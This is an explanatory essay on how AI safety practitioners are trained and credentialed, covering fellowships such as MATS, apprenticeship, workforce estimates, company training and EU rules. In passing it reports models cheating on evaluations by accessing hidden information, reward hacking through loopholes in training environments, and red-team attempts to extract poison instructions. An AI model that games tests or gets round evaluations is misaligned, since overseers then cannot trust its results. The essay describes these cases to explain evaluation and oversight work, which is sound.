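# Training and certifying AI safety practitioners: apprenticeship, credentials and the responsibility of industry

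## AI safety work, and what training and certification mean

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through misuse, through error, or by pursuing goals their makers did not intend. An AI safety practitioner is anyone whose job is to research, test, audit, implement or govern the safety of such systems. The occupation is young, and people enter it from physics doctorates, software teams, law firms and short placements with a researcher. Unlike doctors and airline pilots, who need recognised training and a licence before they start, AI safety practitioners have no agreed training or proof of competence, and there is little agreement on who should pay for either. Even in Britain, where the government is trying to build a profession, the field still lacked a competency framework, clear career paths and a professional body in June 2026, according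 to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), an article from techUK, the British technology industry's trade association.

### The kinds of work

Safety researchers look for new ways to understand and control what a model does. For example, a researcher might train a small language model to pursue a hidden goal, then give it to colleagues who do not know the goal, to test whether their methods for inspecting the model's internal computations can reveal the goal.

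Model evaluation measures what an AI system can do and how it behaves. METR, an American research nonprofit, tests whether the most advanced models can carry out long tasks without anyone directing the steps. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, the abilities METR examines include finding and exploiting security holes, acquiring resources, and behaving in ways that could undermine the tests. In a week's work, an evaluator might give a model a command line and a practice server with a known flaw, run the test forty times, and count how often the model breaks in. Red teaming is adversarial testing, in which the tester tries to provoke harmful output. For instance, a tester might spend a day trying to persuade a chatbot to explain how to make a poison after it has refused.

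Building safeguards into products is engineering. If the red team succeeds with the poison, someone has to build a filter that catches such requests among millions of others without slowing the service or refusing a student who asks about the chemistry of pesticides.

Auditors check a system, or the organisation behind it, against a set of criteria. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, distinguish a technical audit, which measures the accuracy or bias of a system's inputs and outputs, from a compliance audit, which checks whether an organisation has taken the steps a rule requires. For software that ranks job applicants, a technical auditor might compare how often it recommends men and women with similar records. A compliance auditor would ask for the software's impact assessment and check who signed it.

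Auditing is part of what the British government calls AI assurance, which means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system deserves trust. The term also covers red teaming and impact assessments, so these jobs overlap, and one person may do several of them.

Governance work covers rules inside and outside companies. A typical task is writing a four-page brief to explain to legislators with no technical background what a proposed duty to report AI incidents would require a company to disclose, and what the duty would miss.

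### Research and implementation at the AI companies

At the leading AI companies, safety research and building safeguards are separate jobs, and people enter them by different routes. MATS Research, an organisation that places aspiring researchers with mentors, found this in 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Researchers explore and test ideas, and implementers build the ideas that work into a production system. There, a measure that reduces harmful answers is of little use to the company if it also makes the model worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right.

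Outsiders can learn much of the research job using published models and rented computing power. They cannot study the implementation job, because its trade-offs appear only in the companies' own systems, and it requires senior software skills that usually take years in industry to acquire. The companies therefore fill implementation posts largely from their existing engineers, who already know the code and the standards for releasing it. Newcomers from fellowships have a better chance of getting research jobs, particularly if they have a specific skill such as evaluating language models. In AI safety, a fellowship is a paid research placement of some months under a mentor, usually with no promise of a job.

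MATS calls its findings a synthesis of impressions, and only some of the interviewees worked at the large companies, so the findings are weak evidence of how many jobs fall on each side of the split. But the split is plausible on general grounds, and it means that no programme outside the companies can teach all of implementation unless the companies open up their code or something very like it.

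### Formal and tacit knowledge

Much of the disagreement over training is about what kind of knowledge the work requires. Formal knowledge is what people can write down, teach from a text and test in an exam. Tacit knowledge is what a person can use but has not put into words, or cannot.

Running a model evaluation takes both kinds of knowledge. If a model breaks into the practice server in 12 of 40 independent attempts, its success rate is 30 per cent. The standard error, the usual measure of how far chance might have moved that figure, is the square root of 0.3 × 0.7 / 40, or about 7 percentage points. So 14 successes in 40 attempts by a second model would not show that it is better. Knowing how to work this out is formal knowledge, which a student can learn from a statistics textbook in an afternoon and an examiner can mark right or wrong.

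The evaluator then reads the records of the 28 failures. In a few, the model stopped after an odd error message, in a pattern that suggests a fault in the test rather than a lack of skill. One of the 12 successes came too quickly. That may mean nothing, or the model may have found the answer in a file it should not have been able to open. Business Standard reports that METR found an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheating on difficult evaluations by accessing hidden information. An evaluator who has read thousands of such records may have a tacit sense that a run looks wrong well before being able to say why. Once somebody works out the reason, part of it can go into a checklist for the next person, though people disagree about how much.

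Practitioners say other parts of the field involve tacit knowledge too. Researchers speak of research taste, the ability to judge which questions are worth pursuing and how to scope them. In governance, MATS Research's interviewees thought nobody could learn political timing, or how to work with people across party lines, from reading alone.

### Apprenticeship, certification, accreditation and licensing

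Apprenticeship means learning a trade by doing real work under a skilled practitioner, for a set period and on agreed terms. AI safety fellowships also involve mentoring and real work, but they are much shorter than most apprenticeships in the older trades, and the mentor's organisation seldom takes on any duty to keep the learner on.

The terms for proving competence are easy to confuse, partly because people use them loosely. A single example, an imaginary auditor of recruitment software, can illustrate each of them.

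An auditor gains certification by taking a course, passing an examination and receiving a statement from some body that she has met its criteria. Employers may value the certificate or ignore it, and people without one may still work as auditors. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) distinguishes certification from professional registration, in which a recognised authority for the occupation assesses a person's existing skills and experience against a professional standard.

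A practitioner's certificate is only as credible as the body that issued it. Accreditation means that a higher authority has inspected that body and found it fit to examine people. In Britain, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service does this. Such an authority can also accredit the firm a practitioner works for. In September 2025 several certificates in AI assurance were already on sale in Britain, but no accredited organisation had issued any of them, and the UK government thought their quality was hard to judge. Groves and colleagues apply the term "accreditation" only to organisations in their glossary, but elsewhere they also write of accrediting professionals.

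Licensing goes further by making it illegal to do certain work without official approval. Under a licensing law, our auditor would need a licence to sign an audit. Most countries license dentists in this way. A milder kind of law protects only a title, such as "chartered surveyor", so anyone may do the work but only qualified people may use the title.

All of these concern people and organisations. Certifying an AI product, or a procedure such as a bias test, is a separate matter, since a competent auditor may well find that a product fails.

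Assessments are also classified by the assessor's independence from the company being assessed. Groves and colleagues define a first-party assessment as one that a company makes of its own products, and a second-party assessment as one that an outside firm makes under a contract with the company. A third-party assessor has no contract with the company and might be appointed by a government or other institution. These differences matter because an assessor who depends on the client for the next contract has a reason to be lenient. In practice, the distinction between second and third party is not always clear, and the British roadmap uses "third-party" for outside providers in general, including those whose customers pay them for the audit.

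### How many people do this work

There is no census, and the figures in circulation count very different groups.

The dedicated AI safety field is small. The organisations known to work on it had an estimated total of roughly 1,100 full-time posts worldwide in 2025, about 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. This is probably an undercount, because it omits academics who work on safety without calling it that, and its estimates for large companies are poor. For example, it includes about 40 technical staff at Anthropic.

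A later count concentrated on those companies. For her column *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, which Mint carried in March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked them how many people they had working on safety. They gave no figures, so she turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3 per cent of their more than 11,000 employees. Glass.ai counted broadly, including people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", participants in bug bounty schemes and fellows on temporary contracts. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimate too low, though none offered a better one. Anthropic objected that the 119 people credited to it left out many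 whose daily work is reducing risk, since safety is part of the job in all its key teams. That may be true, and such counts are difficult because definitions differ on whether an engineer who spends a third of the week on safeguards is a safety practitioner.

Any count of the whole field has similar problems. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026), notes from a headcount made for MATS in spring 2026, mentions one man listed in a senior position at four organisations, and a programme for young researchers that devotes perhaps 10 to 25 per cent of its effort to AI. Contractors are just as hard to classify. The person who did the count was a contractor and was not included in the total.

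The assurance workforce is much larger. In June 2026 techUK put it at over 12,000 people in the United Kingdom alone. That figure seems to come from *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI*, a 2024 market study by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which estimated 12,572 employees at 524 firms. Only 84 of those firms specialised in assurance. The rest were 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms that offered assurance among other services, and 33 companies that had adopted AI and did assurance in-house. The specialists and developers together employed 96 per cent of the workforce. The study left out charities, universities and research institutes because they do not sell services, and it included consulting, advice and training as well as technical testing.

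| Count | Estimate | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated AI safety organisations, worldwide, 2025 | about 1,100 full-time posts | Technical research, governance, policy and advocacy; patchy on companies and universities |
| Four leading AI companies, March 2026 | 373 people | Staff whom Glass.ai could identify from public sources, some on temporary contracts |
| UK assurance firms, 2024 | 12,572 employees | Commercial suppliers of assurance, including consultants and trainers; no charities or universities |

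These rows can't be added together, because the first two overlap and the third may overlap with both. But the difference in scale is too large to be explained by how the figures were produced. One country's assurance firms employ about eleven times as many people as all the world's dedicated safety organisations, and most people in that larger group probably never do research on the most advanced models. An examination designed for thousands of auditors of business software could be quite wrong for a few hundred researchers, and personal mentoring that works for the researchers would be hard to extend to the auditors.

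### Four positions

Proposals for training and certifying these people fall into four broad positions, which can be combined.

- Apprenticeship with experienced researchers: beginners should learn by doing real research under someone who does it well, and that person's judgement of them is the best evidence of competence.
- Training inside the AI companies: the companies should teach safety work themselves, since they own the systems on which people must learn it and create much of the need for it.
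- Voluntary certificates: professional bodies should set a syllabus and an examination, and leave employers and clients to decide what a pass is worth.
- Publicly backed accreditation or licensing: the state, or a body under its supervision, should decide who is fit to train, certify or audit, and for the most dangerous work should keep everyone else out.

They disagree on several questions, including whether anybody can test the competence that matters. If most of that competence is tacit, an examination will measure the wrong thing, and a licence based on the examination will require practitioners to pass it anyway.

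Another question is who will pay for training. Many safety skills are as useful to other employers as to the one that taught them, so a company that trains people well may lose them to competitors.

Whether the AI industry can police itself became a practical question in 2026. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body with federal oversight, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers and sets their qualifying examinations. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning one without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said industry-led standards would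 complement mandatory federal safeguards and not replace them.

All four positions assume that novices can practise on simpler tasks before taking on harder ones, but AI systems are now doing more and more of those simpler tasks, so beginners may no longer have work to learn on.

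## The case for apprenticeship with experienced researchers

Supporters of apprenticeship think that people learn judgement by working beside someone who has it. They also trust a mentor's assessment over a certificate, because a mentor who has spent months watching a beginner choose questions, run experiments and recover from mistakes knows more about the beginner's competence than an examiner could learn in a day.

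### The apprentice experiment

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), tried apprenticeship with one person in 2021. In *The Apprentice Experiment* (2021), he argued that many research skills are so ingrained in the people who have them that a teacher would not think to mention them. Students learn these skills by watching the teacher, trying the work themselves and getting the teacher's comments, ideally every day. Wentworth later added that a mentor can also speed up learning that a textbook could provide, mainly by spotting mistakes early. He thought one-to-one contact was almost the only way to learn the ingrained skills.

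Wentworth also argued that employers mostly look for people who already have the skills they want, and that this becomes very hard when a job needs many skills at once. Suppose one candidate in ten has any given skill, and having one skill makes a person no more likely to have another. An employer who needs one skill must test about ten people, and an employer who needs four must test about 10,000. Training time grows far more slowly, since four skills that each take six months to teach take two years in total. Skills tend to go together, so the search is easier than in this example, but his general point seems right for work that needs an unusual combination of skills.

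The apprentice, whom Wentworth calls Aysajan, taught at a Canadian business school and had a doctorate in operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics. Wentworth had planned to choose more or less at random among people with basic technical skills, because he would learn little about the training if an obvious star succeeded. Instead he took Aysajan, who had asked on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers write, whether anyone wanted an apprentice. Wentworth admitted that someone bold enough to ask might not be typical.

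Wentworth and Aysajan planned to spend a few months on hard problems, mostly outside AI. Aysajan read through lists of unsolved problems, did writing exercises and discussed with Wentworth how to model a change in India's farm subsidies. Wentworth set no measure of success because he expected success to be obvious.

In a later comment, Wentworth wrote that regular practice on hard problems never properly got going. He had let Aysajan choose the problems, and now thought he should have assigned them, at least early on. The two had also studied technical material before Aysajan had learned to test each abstract claim against a concrete example, a gap Wentworth noticed only late. After working with groups, he concluded that about three people working full time in one room got much more out of the same amount of his attention. Another LessWrong contributor who copied the experiment called it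 a disaster, and did better after giving up on teaching and handing young helpers the tedious work instead.

Wentworth took what he had learned to the summer 2022 round of MATS, the fellowship that MATS Research runs. *MATS Models* (2022) describes how he put participants in teams of three: a theorist, an experimentalist, and someone to draw out the others' ideas and write them up. He also wrote exercises for skills he had found hard to explain. In one, a participant reads the summary of a paper from an unfamiliar field and stops after every sentence to invent a concrete example, while a partner complains that the example is still too vague. Two strangers could do this from the written instructions, but an exercise on designing quick experiments still relied heavily on Wentworth commenting on each group's ideas in person. Participants said they got a lot out of the workshops, but he had no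 idea whether the skills lasted.

By December 2024 Wentworth had lost most of his faith in training. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) he wrote that progress on the hardest problems takes roughly the ability and knowledge of a physics postdoc, and that nothing replaces years of technical study. One apprentice and a summer of workshops are too little evidence to settle whether apprenticeship works. Still, a physics doctorate usually involves several years of research under a supervisor, so his change of mind counts against short apprenticeships more than long ones. Wentworth has only an undergraduate degree and taught himself much of the rest, which counts somewhat against the view that beginners need a mentor at all.

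### How a fellowship works

Current fellowships are more organised than Wentworth's experiment. MATS reported having 631 alumni and more than 100 mentors by August 2026. Its basic programme runs for 12 weeks, mainly in Berkeley and London, and pays fellows a stipend.

About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 round of MATS, and about 120 received offers. MATS used a language model to remove applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard, then used language models to score the rest. On the track for experimental research, research skills counted for 50 per cent of the score, technical skills for 35 per cent and soft skills for 15 per cent. MATS multiplied the research mark by 0.85 for applicants whose background was adjacent to the projects they had applied for, and by 0.6 for those whose background was distant.

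Suppose an applicant earns 80 out of 100 for research and 70 for each of the other two. The total is 75 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant. If their background is distant, the research mark falls to 48 and the total to 59, even though their research is just as good. The 600 or so applicants with the highest scores went on to apply to particular mentors.

For the round that begins in January 2027, MATS asks applicants for two references, though it contacts referees for only some of those who pass the first stage. Candidates for experimental work may also sit standardised assessments of programming and research taste. It is a little odd to test applicants to an apprenticeship for research taste, whether or not such tests predict performance. Applicants then choose among "streams", each led by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. The mentors read the applications,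 often hold interviews or set a trial task, and rank the people they would like to work with. Applicants also rank the streams, and MATS uses both sets of rankings to decide offers.

The AI companies select fellows in a similar way. Candidates for the Anthropic Fellows Program go through a reference check, technical assessments, interviews and a discussion of research, according to Anthropic. The OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which OpenAI (2026) announced in April, also requires references. Both companies say they care more about research ability than credentials.

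Most MATS fellows spend the early weeks working out a project with their mentor. They have typically had to write a research plan and later present a poster to others in the field. At Anthropic, mentors pitch ideas, and the fellows choose among them and shape the project over four months. One group of fellows gave a model a preference for owls, had it generate lists of numbers, and trained a second model on those lists. The second model acquired the preference, although the numbers had no apparent connection with owls. This happened only when both models came from the same base model. A beginner doing such a project has to decide what would count as a surprising result and which mundane explanations to rule out before believing it.

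MATS also gives each fellow a research manager, who checks on progress, helps with stalled projects and offers advice on papers and careers. When MATS introduced such support staff, it explained in 2023 that it wanted to keep support separate from evaluation, so that fellows could get help with problems they would not take to their mentor. This addresses a weakness of apprenticeship, which is that beginners who are lost have a good reason to hide their difficulties from their mentor, the person best able to help, because they will soon need a reference.

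After the 12 weeks, fellows can apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months. According to MATS, the decision depends on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's plan and poster. About three-quarters of fellows continue, so most spend nine to fifteen months in the programme. The extension accounts for about 60 per cent of the total time that fellows spend in MATS.

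The last step is finding a job, and the programmes promise little on this. Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025 and that over 35 per cent of past fellows have joined the company full time to work on safety, but it does not guarantee a job offer. OpenAI's first group started in September 2026 and will finish in February 2027. OpenAI expects each fellow to produce substantial work, such as a paper or a dataset, but its announcement does not mention jobs.

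### How far these are apprenticeships

Like the older apprenticeships, fellowships offer real work under a skilled supervisor, but they are shorter and lack the employer's commitment. Anthropic launched its fellowship programme as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people and specified that they would not be its employees.

Fellowships also have no common standard for completion, so two people who finished different fellowships, or the same one under different mentors, may have learned quite different things. MATS advises people who mainly want structured courses or a credential to consider going elsewhere.

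The fellows' tools also limit what they can learn. Anthropic's fellows mostly use published models and the interfaces the company sells to the public. OpenAI's fellows get credits for its models but no access to its internal systems. So even the companies' own fellowships teach research but very little implementation.

### Why employers want a mentor's word

Employers put great weight on references, mainly, it seems, because supervisors are scarce. Interviewees told MATS Research in late 2025 that a senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops. An organisation may have the money for another junior but nobody to train them. It therefore looks for people who need almost no supervision, and tries hard to avoid a bad hire, because a struggling recruit would take up the time of its few supervisors.

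In this situation, the best evidence about a candidate comes from having worked with them, or from a trusted colleague who has. The interviewees ranked this above credentials, interviews and even publications. The employer must know the referee's standards, since, as one interviewee complained, every professor calls their students brilliant. An employer learns more from a mentor who has supervised a dozen fellows and says the candidate was the second best of them at noticing when an experiment had gone wrong, particularly if the best one already works for that employer.

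The employers also suggested that every fellow should leave with a structured written evaluation from their mentor, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. This would make apprenticeship somewhat more like certification, with the mentor as examiner. It might help good fellows whose mentors are not well connected, since employers could at least compare fellows on the same criteria. But a rating of four out of five for independence means little unless the employer knows how often that mentor gives a four. Mentors also have a reason to rate generously, because their fellows' success reflects well on them. Unless someone compares the ratings with how fellows later perform, the evaluations could become as uninformative as the professors' letters.

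Some interviewees doubted that three months were enough for a mentor to judge a fellow. A fellow may do well because the mentor corrects the project's course every week, and the mentor may not find out how the fellow would do without those corrections. Others wanted a four-week trial, which would let them look at four or five times as many people but produce little research. Four weeks may well be enough to see whether someone fits into a team, but hardly enough to see whether they can run a project alone.

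For governance jobs, the interviewees recommended placing people directly in congressional offices, government agencies and think tanks, because projects done in isolation teach little about how policy gets made. A placement can teach someone whom to call before a committee vote, for example. The interviewees also complained that many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch, but this is a weaker argument for apprenticeship because people could learn those facts quickly from a book.

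These interviews call for some caution because MATS Research chose whom to interview and runs a fellowship that produces the references its interviewees say they want. Their answers are convincing evidence of how employers hire, but much weaker evidence of whether they hire well, since an employer who hires only people with a strong reference never learns how the others would have done.

### What happens to fellows afterwards

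In the third quarter of 2025, MATS surveyed its alumni on how the programme had helped them. The 123 responses came from people who chose to answer and who were probably more successful and more attached to the programme than average. They most often mentioned better research or technical skill (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from their mentor (21). Another 13 mentioned individual support from MATS staff.

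So skill leads only narrowly. The CV, the connections and the reference all help other people to find or trust a fellow, and together they received 75 mentions. This is what one would expect if a fellowship served as a credential as well as training, whatever its organisers intend. It does not mean that the fellows learned little, since a reference is valuable partly because the referee has something to vouch for.

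An earlier MATS survey also suggests that participants benefit from their peers as well as their mentors. In 2024, 72 per cent of the alumni surveyed called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 82 per cent said the same of their peers. The less useful mentors generally had very little time. Wentworth had come to a similar view of the value of peers in small teams.

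Most alumni appear to stay in the field. MATS reports that 75 per cent of those who graduated before 2026 work in AI safety or security. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, and puts the share at about 80 per cent. Clay made this estimate quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement of what counted as AI safety. In reply to a reader, he estimated that about 4.5 per cent, or 30 people, had gone to the leading AI companies in jobs outside the safety teams. He could include only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who left the field may be less inclined to do so.

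None of these figures measures how much the fellowships contributed. A programme that accepts about one applicant in eighteen, as MATS did in summer 2026, will pick many people who would have entered the field anyway. Clay lists this problem among the questions his data leave open. Comparing applicants who barely got in with those who barely missed would be more informative.

Clay found that 139 of the 647 people, or 21.5 per cent, had done more than one fellowship, and that 72 had done another one afterwards. The share was 6.9 per cent for MATS and 20.2 per cent for ERA, another research fellowship. Clay thought this inefficient, because none of the nine programmes is meant to be much more advanced than the others. If people finish an apprenticeship and start another at the same level, either the first did not teach them enough or they had no job to go to. But one reader replied that moving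 into a new field may take some people three months and others six. That seems a fair defence of a second fellowship, and also an argument for making the first one longer, as MATS does with its extension.

### How fast the number of mentors can grow

If apprenticeship depends on experienced researchers, it can grow only as fast as their number does. In an illustrative example with assumed numbers, each mentor takes two fellows a year, one fellow in ten is working as a mentor three years later, and nobody stops mentoring.

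Let M(t) be the number of mentors in year t. The new mentors in that year come from the fellows of three years before, so

M(t) = M(t − 1) + 0.1 × 2 × M(t − 3).

If there were 75 mentors in 2024, they trained 150 fellows, and 15 of those become mentors in 2027. With 100 mentors in 2026, there are 115 in 2027, a rise of 15 per cent. If the number of mentors grows by a constant factor g each year, then g³ = g² + 0.2, which gives g ≈ 1.15. At that rate, the number of mentors doubles in about five years.

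Growth depends heavily on how many fellows become mentors and how long they continue. If 5 per cent of mentors stop each year, growth falls to about 11 per cent and doubling takes six and a half years. If one fellow in five becomes a mentor rather than one in ten, growth rises to about 25 per cent and doubling takes three years. Keeping people in the field until they can teach may therefore do as much for its growth as admitting more beginners.

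The number of people who want to learn has grown much faster than any of these rates. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published by Transformer, reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, while the mentors in the example would increase by half in that time. Mentors could each take more fellows, and research managers and small teams make their time go further. But mentors can't keep taking more fellows for long if those with the least time already give the least value. Supervision is also not the limit everywhere, since MATS Research found that some larger organisations had room for more juniors but could not get approval for the posts.

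### Closed networks

A hiring system that relies on references works badly for people whom nobody in the field knows. In interviews in 2026, experienced professionals from government, law, technology and other fields described trying to get into AI safety. Nine candidates said they did not know which signals mattered to employers. Three organisations said they had difficulty judging credentials from outside the field, and five people involved in hiring described questions about values that in practice tested whether the candidate had been to the right events and knew the right vocabulary. One senior professional went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. The people interviewed had agreed to discuss their difficulties, so the interviews do not show how common such experiences are, but the complaints match what the employers told MATS Research about their own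 methods.

Employers have a practical reason to prefer people they know. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently been choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger from the internet. This preference is understandable when a single post attracts hundreds of applications, many of them written with AI. CVs can also mislead. One organisation in the 2026 interviews found that candidates with strong records in operations did surprisingly badly in trial work, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. That result supports the apprenticeship view that employers should watch people work, but it also shows that they can miss good candidates if they only watch people they know.

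Fellowships open the network somewhat, because strangers can apply. MATS and Anthropic both take people without experience in machine learning, the technology behind current AI systems, and about half of MATS fellows come from outside the United States. But a fellowship is then the main way to earn a reference, so much depends on admission. About 2,200 people went through the forms and scores in summer 2026, and a mentor got to know about 120 of them, although supporters of apprenticeship often present a mentor's judgement as the alternative to tests and paper qualifications. The reduction for distant experience also makes the first stage hardest for the kind of outsider described in the 2026 interviews. It may be justified, since a fellow with relevant experience probably needs less of the mentor's time, but it is still a judgement about background.

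### Work other than research

The field also needs people to run organisations, manage projects, choose grants and explain the work to the public. People who run training programmes estimated that more than 20 research fellowships would take 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, while about seven programmes for other work would take around 300. They also reported that a research job attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while other jobs often attract fewer than six qualified applicants even when hundreds of people apply. They had an interest in showing a gap, because they were announcing a new residency for non-research workers at the time.

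A common reply is that researchers can learn to manage. One experienced hiring manager in the field argues that a technical person can become an adequate manager on the job, but a manager without technical knowledge can't easily learn enough to set research priorities. This is plausible for managing a research team, but less so for running a public campaign or a finance department.

Apprenticeship may also be harder to offer in this kind of work, because a beginner who mishandles visas or payroll can do real damage to a small organisation, whereas a beginner's failed experiment usually wastes little more than some of the mentor's time. Even so, MATS now has a track for people who want to found or build organisations, and the new residency planned to take 15 to 30 people for three months in summer 2026, each with a project and a mentor.

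### Inheriting a mentor's assumptions

A beginner who learns research taste from a mentor also picks up the flaws in that mentor's taste. Wentworth thinks this has already happened on a large scale. He imagines two newcomers on short placements. Alice chooses a hard problem, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and leaves for other work. Bob chooses an easier one and has results to show after a few months. Nobody can tell whether they will matter, but he receives more funding and his friends encourage him. After several years of this, most of the field is working on the easier problems, and the people who remain become the next mentors.

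One reviewer of Wentworth's essay replied that much of what he criticises is a sensible preference for problems where progress is possible, and that he was mistaken about the technical background of MATS fellows. Another liked his account of how newcomers shy away from hard problems, but thought that people with well-developed taste could also do great work by following their curiosity. They disagree with him partly about which problems are important, and no study of training can resolve that. But his point about incentives does not depend on his being right about the problems, because a 12-week placement that ends with a poster favours projects that can produce one in that time.

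Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside AI models, shows some signs of the same tendency. Transformer reports complaints from academic language researchers that eager trainees in this area pay little attention to mainstream academic work and so rediscover existing methods. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who work in the area, dryly explained its popularity: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." The article also says that researchers, funders and company staff in the field often know one another socially and work in the same few buildings. For example, Anthropic's and OpenAI's fellows can both work in a Berkeley space run by the organisation Constellation. Transformer has a link to this circle itself, because its main funder also supports MATS.

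Defenders of mentoring answer that a beginner has to start from somebody's assumptions, and that knowing what experienced people have already tried helps newcomers become original sooner. Doctoral students also risk absorbing their supervisor's assumptions, but they normally have outside examiners and several years in which to start disagreeing. A fellow has a few months, and may need the mentor's endorsement for an extension and then a reference for a job. A second mentor with different views would make it safer to disagree, but would also take up more of experienced researchers' scarce time.

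## The case for training inside the AI companies

Supporters of in-house training argue that people have to learn safety work on the systems they will protect. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other developers have the newest models, the code that runs their products and the records of what has gone wrong. Supporters conclude that only these companies can teach much of the work or judge who does it well. A company that trains its own staff also gives them a job, which fellowships, including those run by the companies, seldom promise.

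### What the companies have that others lack

Employers told MATS Research that the missing technical skills included navigating a large production codebase, quickly understanding infrastructure other people built, and coordinating changes across teams. MATS Research considers these skills essential at the leading companies, and they are hard to practise on a small personal project.

Anthropic's work in spring 2026 gives an idea of what a newcomer could learn only inside an AI company. The company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and earns a reward for success. If a task has a loophole, the model may learn to cheat. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company had begun producing these tasks faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes for about a month, rebuilt its review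 process, and flagged more than 10 per cent of the training environments in use for loopholes, broken tasks or wrong settings. Human reviewers had to rule on each flag, and some dismissed real problems as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer.

To decide whether a flag points to a real fault, a reviewer needs the environment, the records of the model's attempts, and some sense of what cheating looks like. The company can check the decision later. Suppose two reviewers each dismiss 100 flags, and a later inspection finds that the first dismissed 5 real faults and the second dismissed 25. If their flags were equally difficult, the company has good evidence that the first reviewer should teach the second. An outside examiner would need the same records to learn this.

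Incident records are useful for teaching too. A company could show a trainee the log of a test that went badly, stop before the mistake, and ask what she would do next. Anthropic has published one such log, from a 2026 incident described below, so outsiders can do this exercise once. Anthropic has many more, and it searched about 481 million transcripts for similar incidents.

But companies can choose to share some of this. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. The employers MATS Research interviewed suggested letting fellows practise on large model codebases and submit changes for review. So the case for training people on company systems is stronger than the case for leaving companies in sole charge of the training.

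### What the companies disclose about training

To judge in-house training, an outsider would want to know who receives it, what they learn and who checks the result. The companies' disclosures about their safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they will manage severe risks, cover who makes decisions but not these details of training. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the decision-making arrangements. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group recommends whether safeguards are good enough to release a model, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. Google DeepMind sends its response plans to internal safety councils. Anthropic's decisions go to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

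The same chain of approval could work well or badly depending on the people in it. An outsider who knows only that an advisory group exists cannot tell what its members had to learn before they joined, who taught them, or whether anyone ever found a candidate unfit.

Anthropic has disclosed that in spring 2026 it temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers from model training to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had returned by early summer. Few other organisations could move that many experienced engineers to protective work so quickly, which is a point in the companies' favour. But Anthropic does not mention instructing the engineers or assessing them individually. They may have learned a good deal about safety work or simply applied skills they already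 had.

AI companies offer courses and certificates to people who use their products, but these do not certify safety practitioners. Someone who passes may know how to write clear instructions for a chatbot or connect a model to a firm's database. The certificate is no evidence that they could design a test for a dangerous ability or notice that a model had cheated on one.

### What European law asks

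Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act is a rule on "AI literacy" among staff at organisations that supply AI systems or use them at work. The consolidated text of the Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms.

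Article 4 originally required these organisations to ensure that their staff were AI literate. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, weakened the duty. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", taking account of what their staff already know and where the systems will be used, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lawmakers said that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller ones in particular.

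An AI company can therefore comply without examining anyone. The value of existing training is also uncertain. interface, a European think tank on technology policy, points out that no published evidence shows that any AI literacy programme does what Article 4 requires. The article is about general awareness, so it would be a poor basis for deciding who should test whether a model can help make a biological weapon.

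The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is more specific. GPAI stands for general-purpose AI, and companies sign the Code voluntarily as a way of showing that they meet the AI Act's rules on such models. Its Safety and Security chapter covers the most capable ones. Signatories must ensure that the teams who evaluate these models combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk they are testing for. The chapter lists three kinds of qualification as indications of this:

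- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent experience in research or engineering, relevant to the risk;
- having designed an evaluation method for the risk that is published and either peer-reviewed or widely used;
- three years' work in a directly relevant field or, if the field is new, equivalent experience from studying it or from working in a field whose knowledge carries over.

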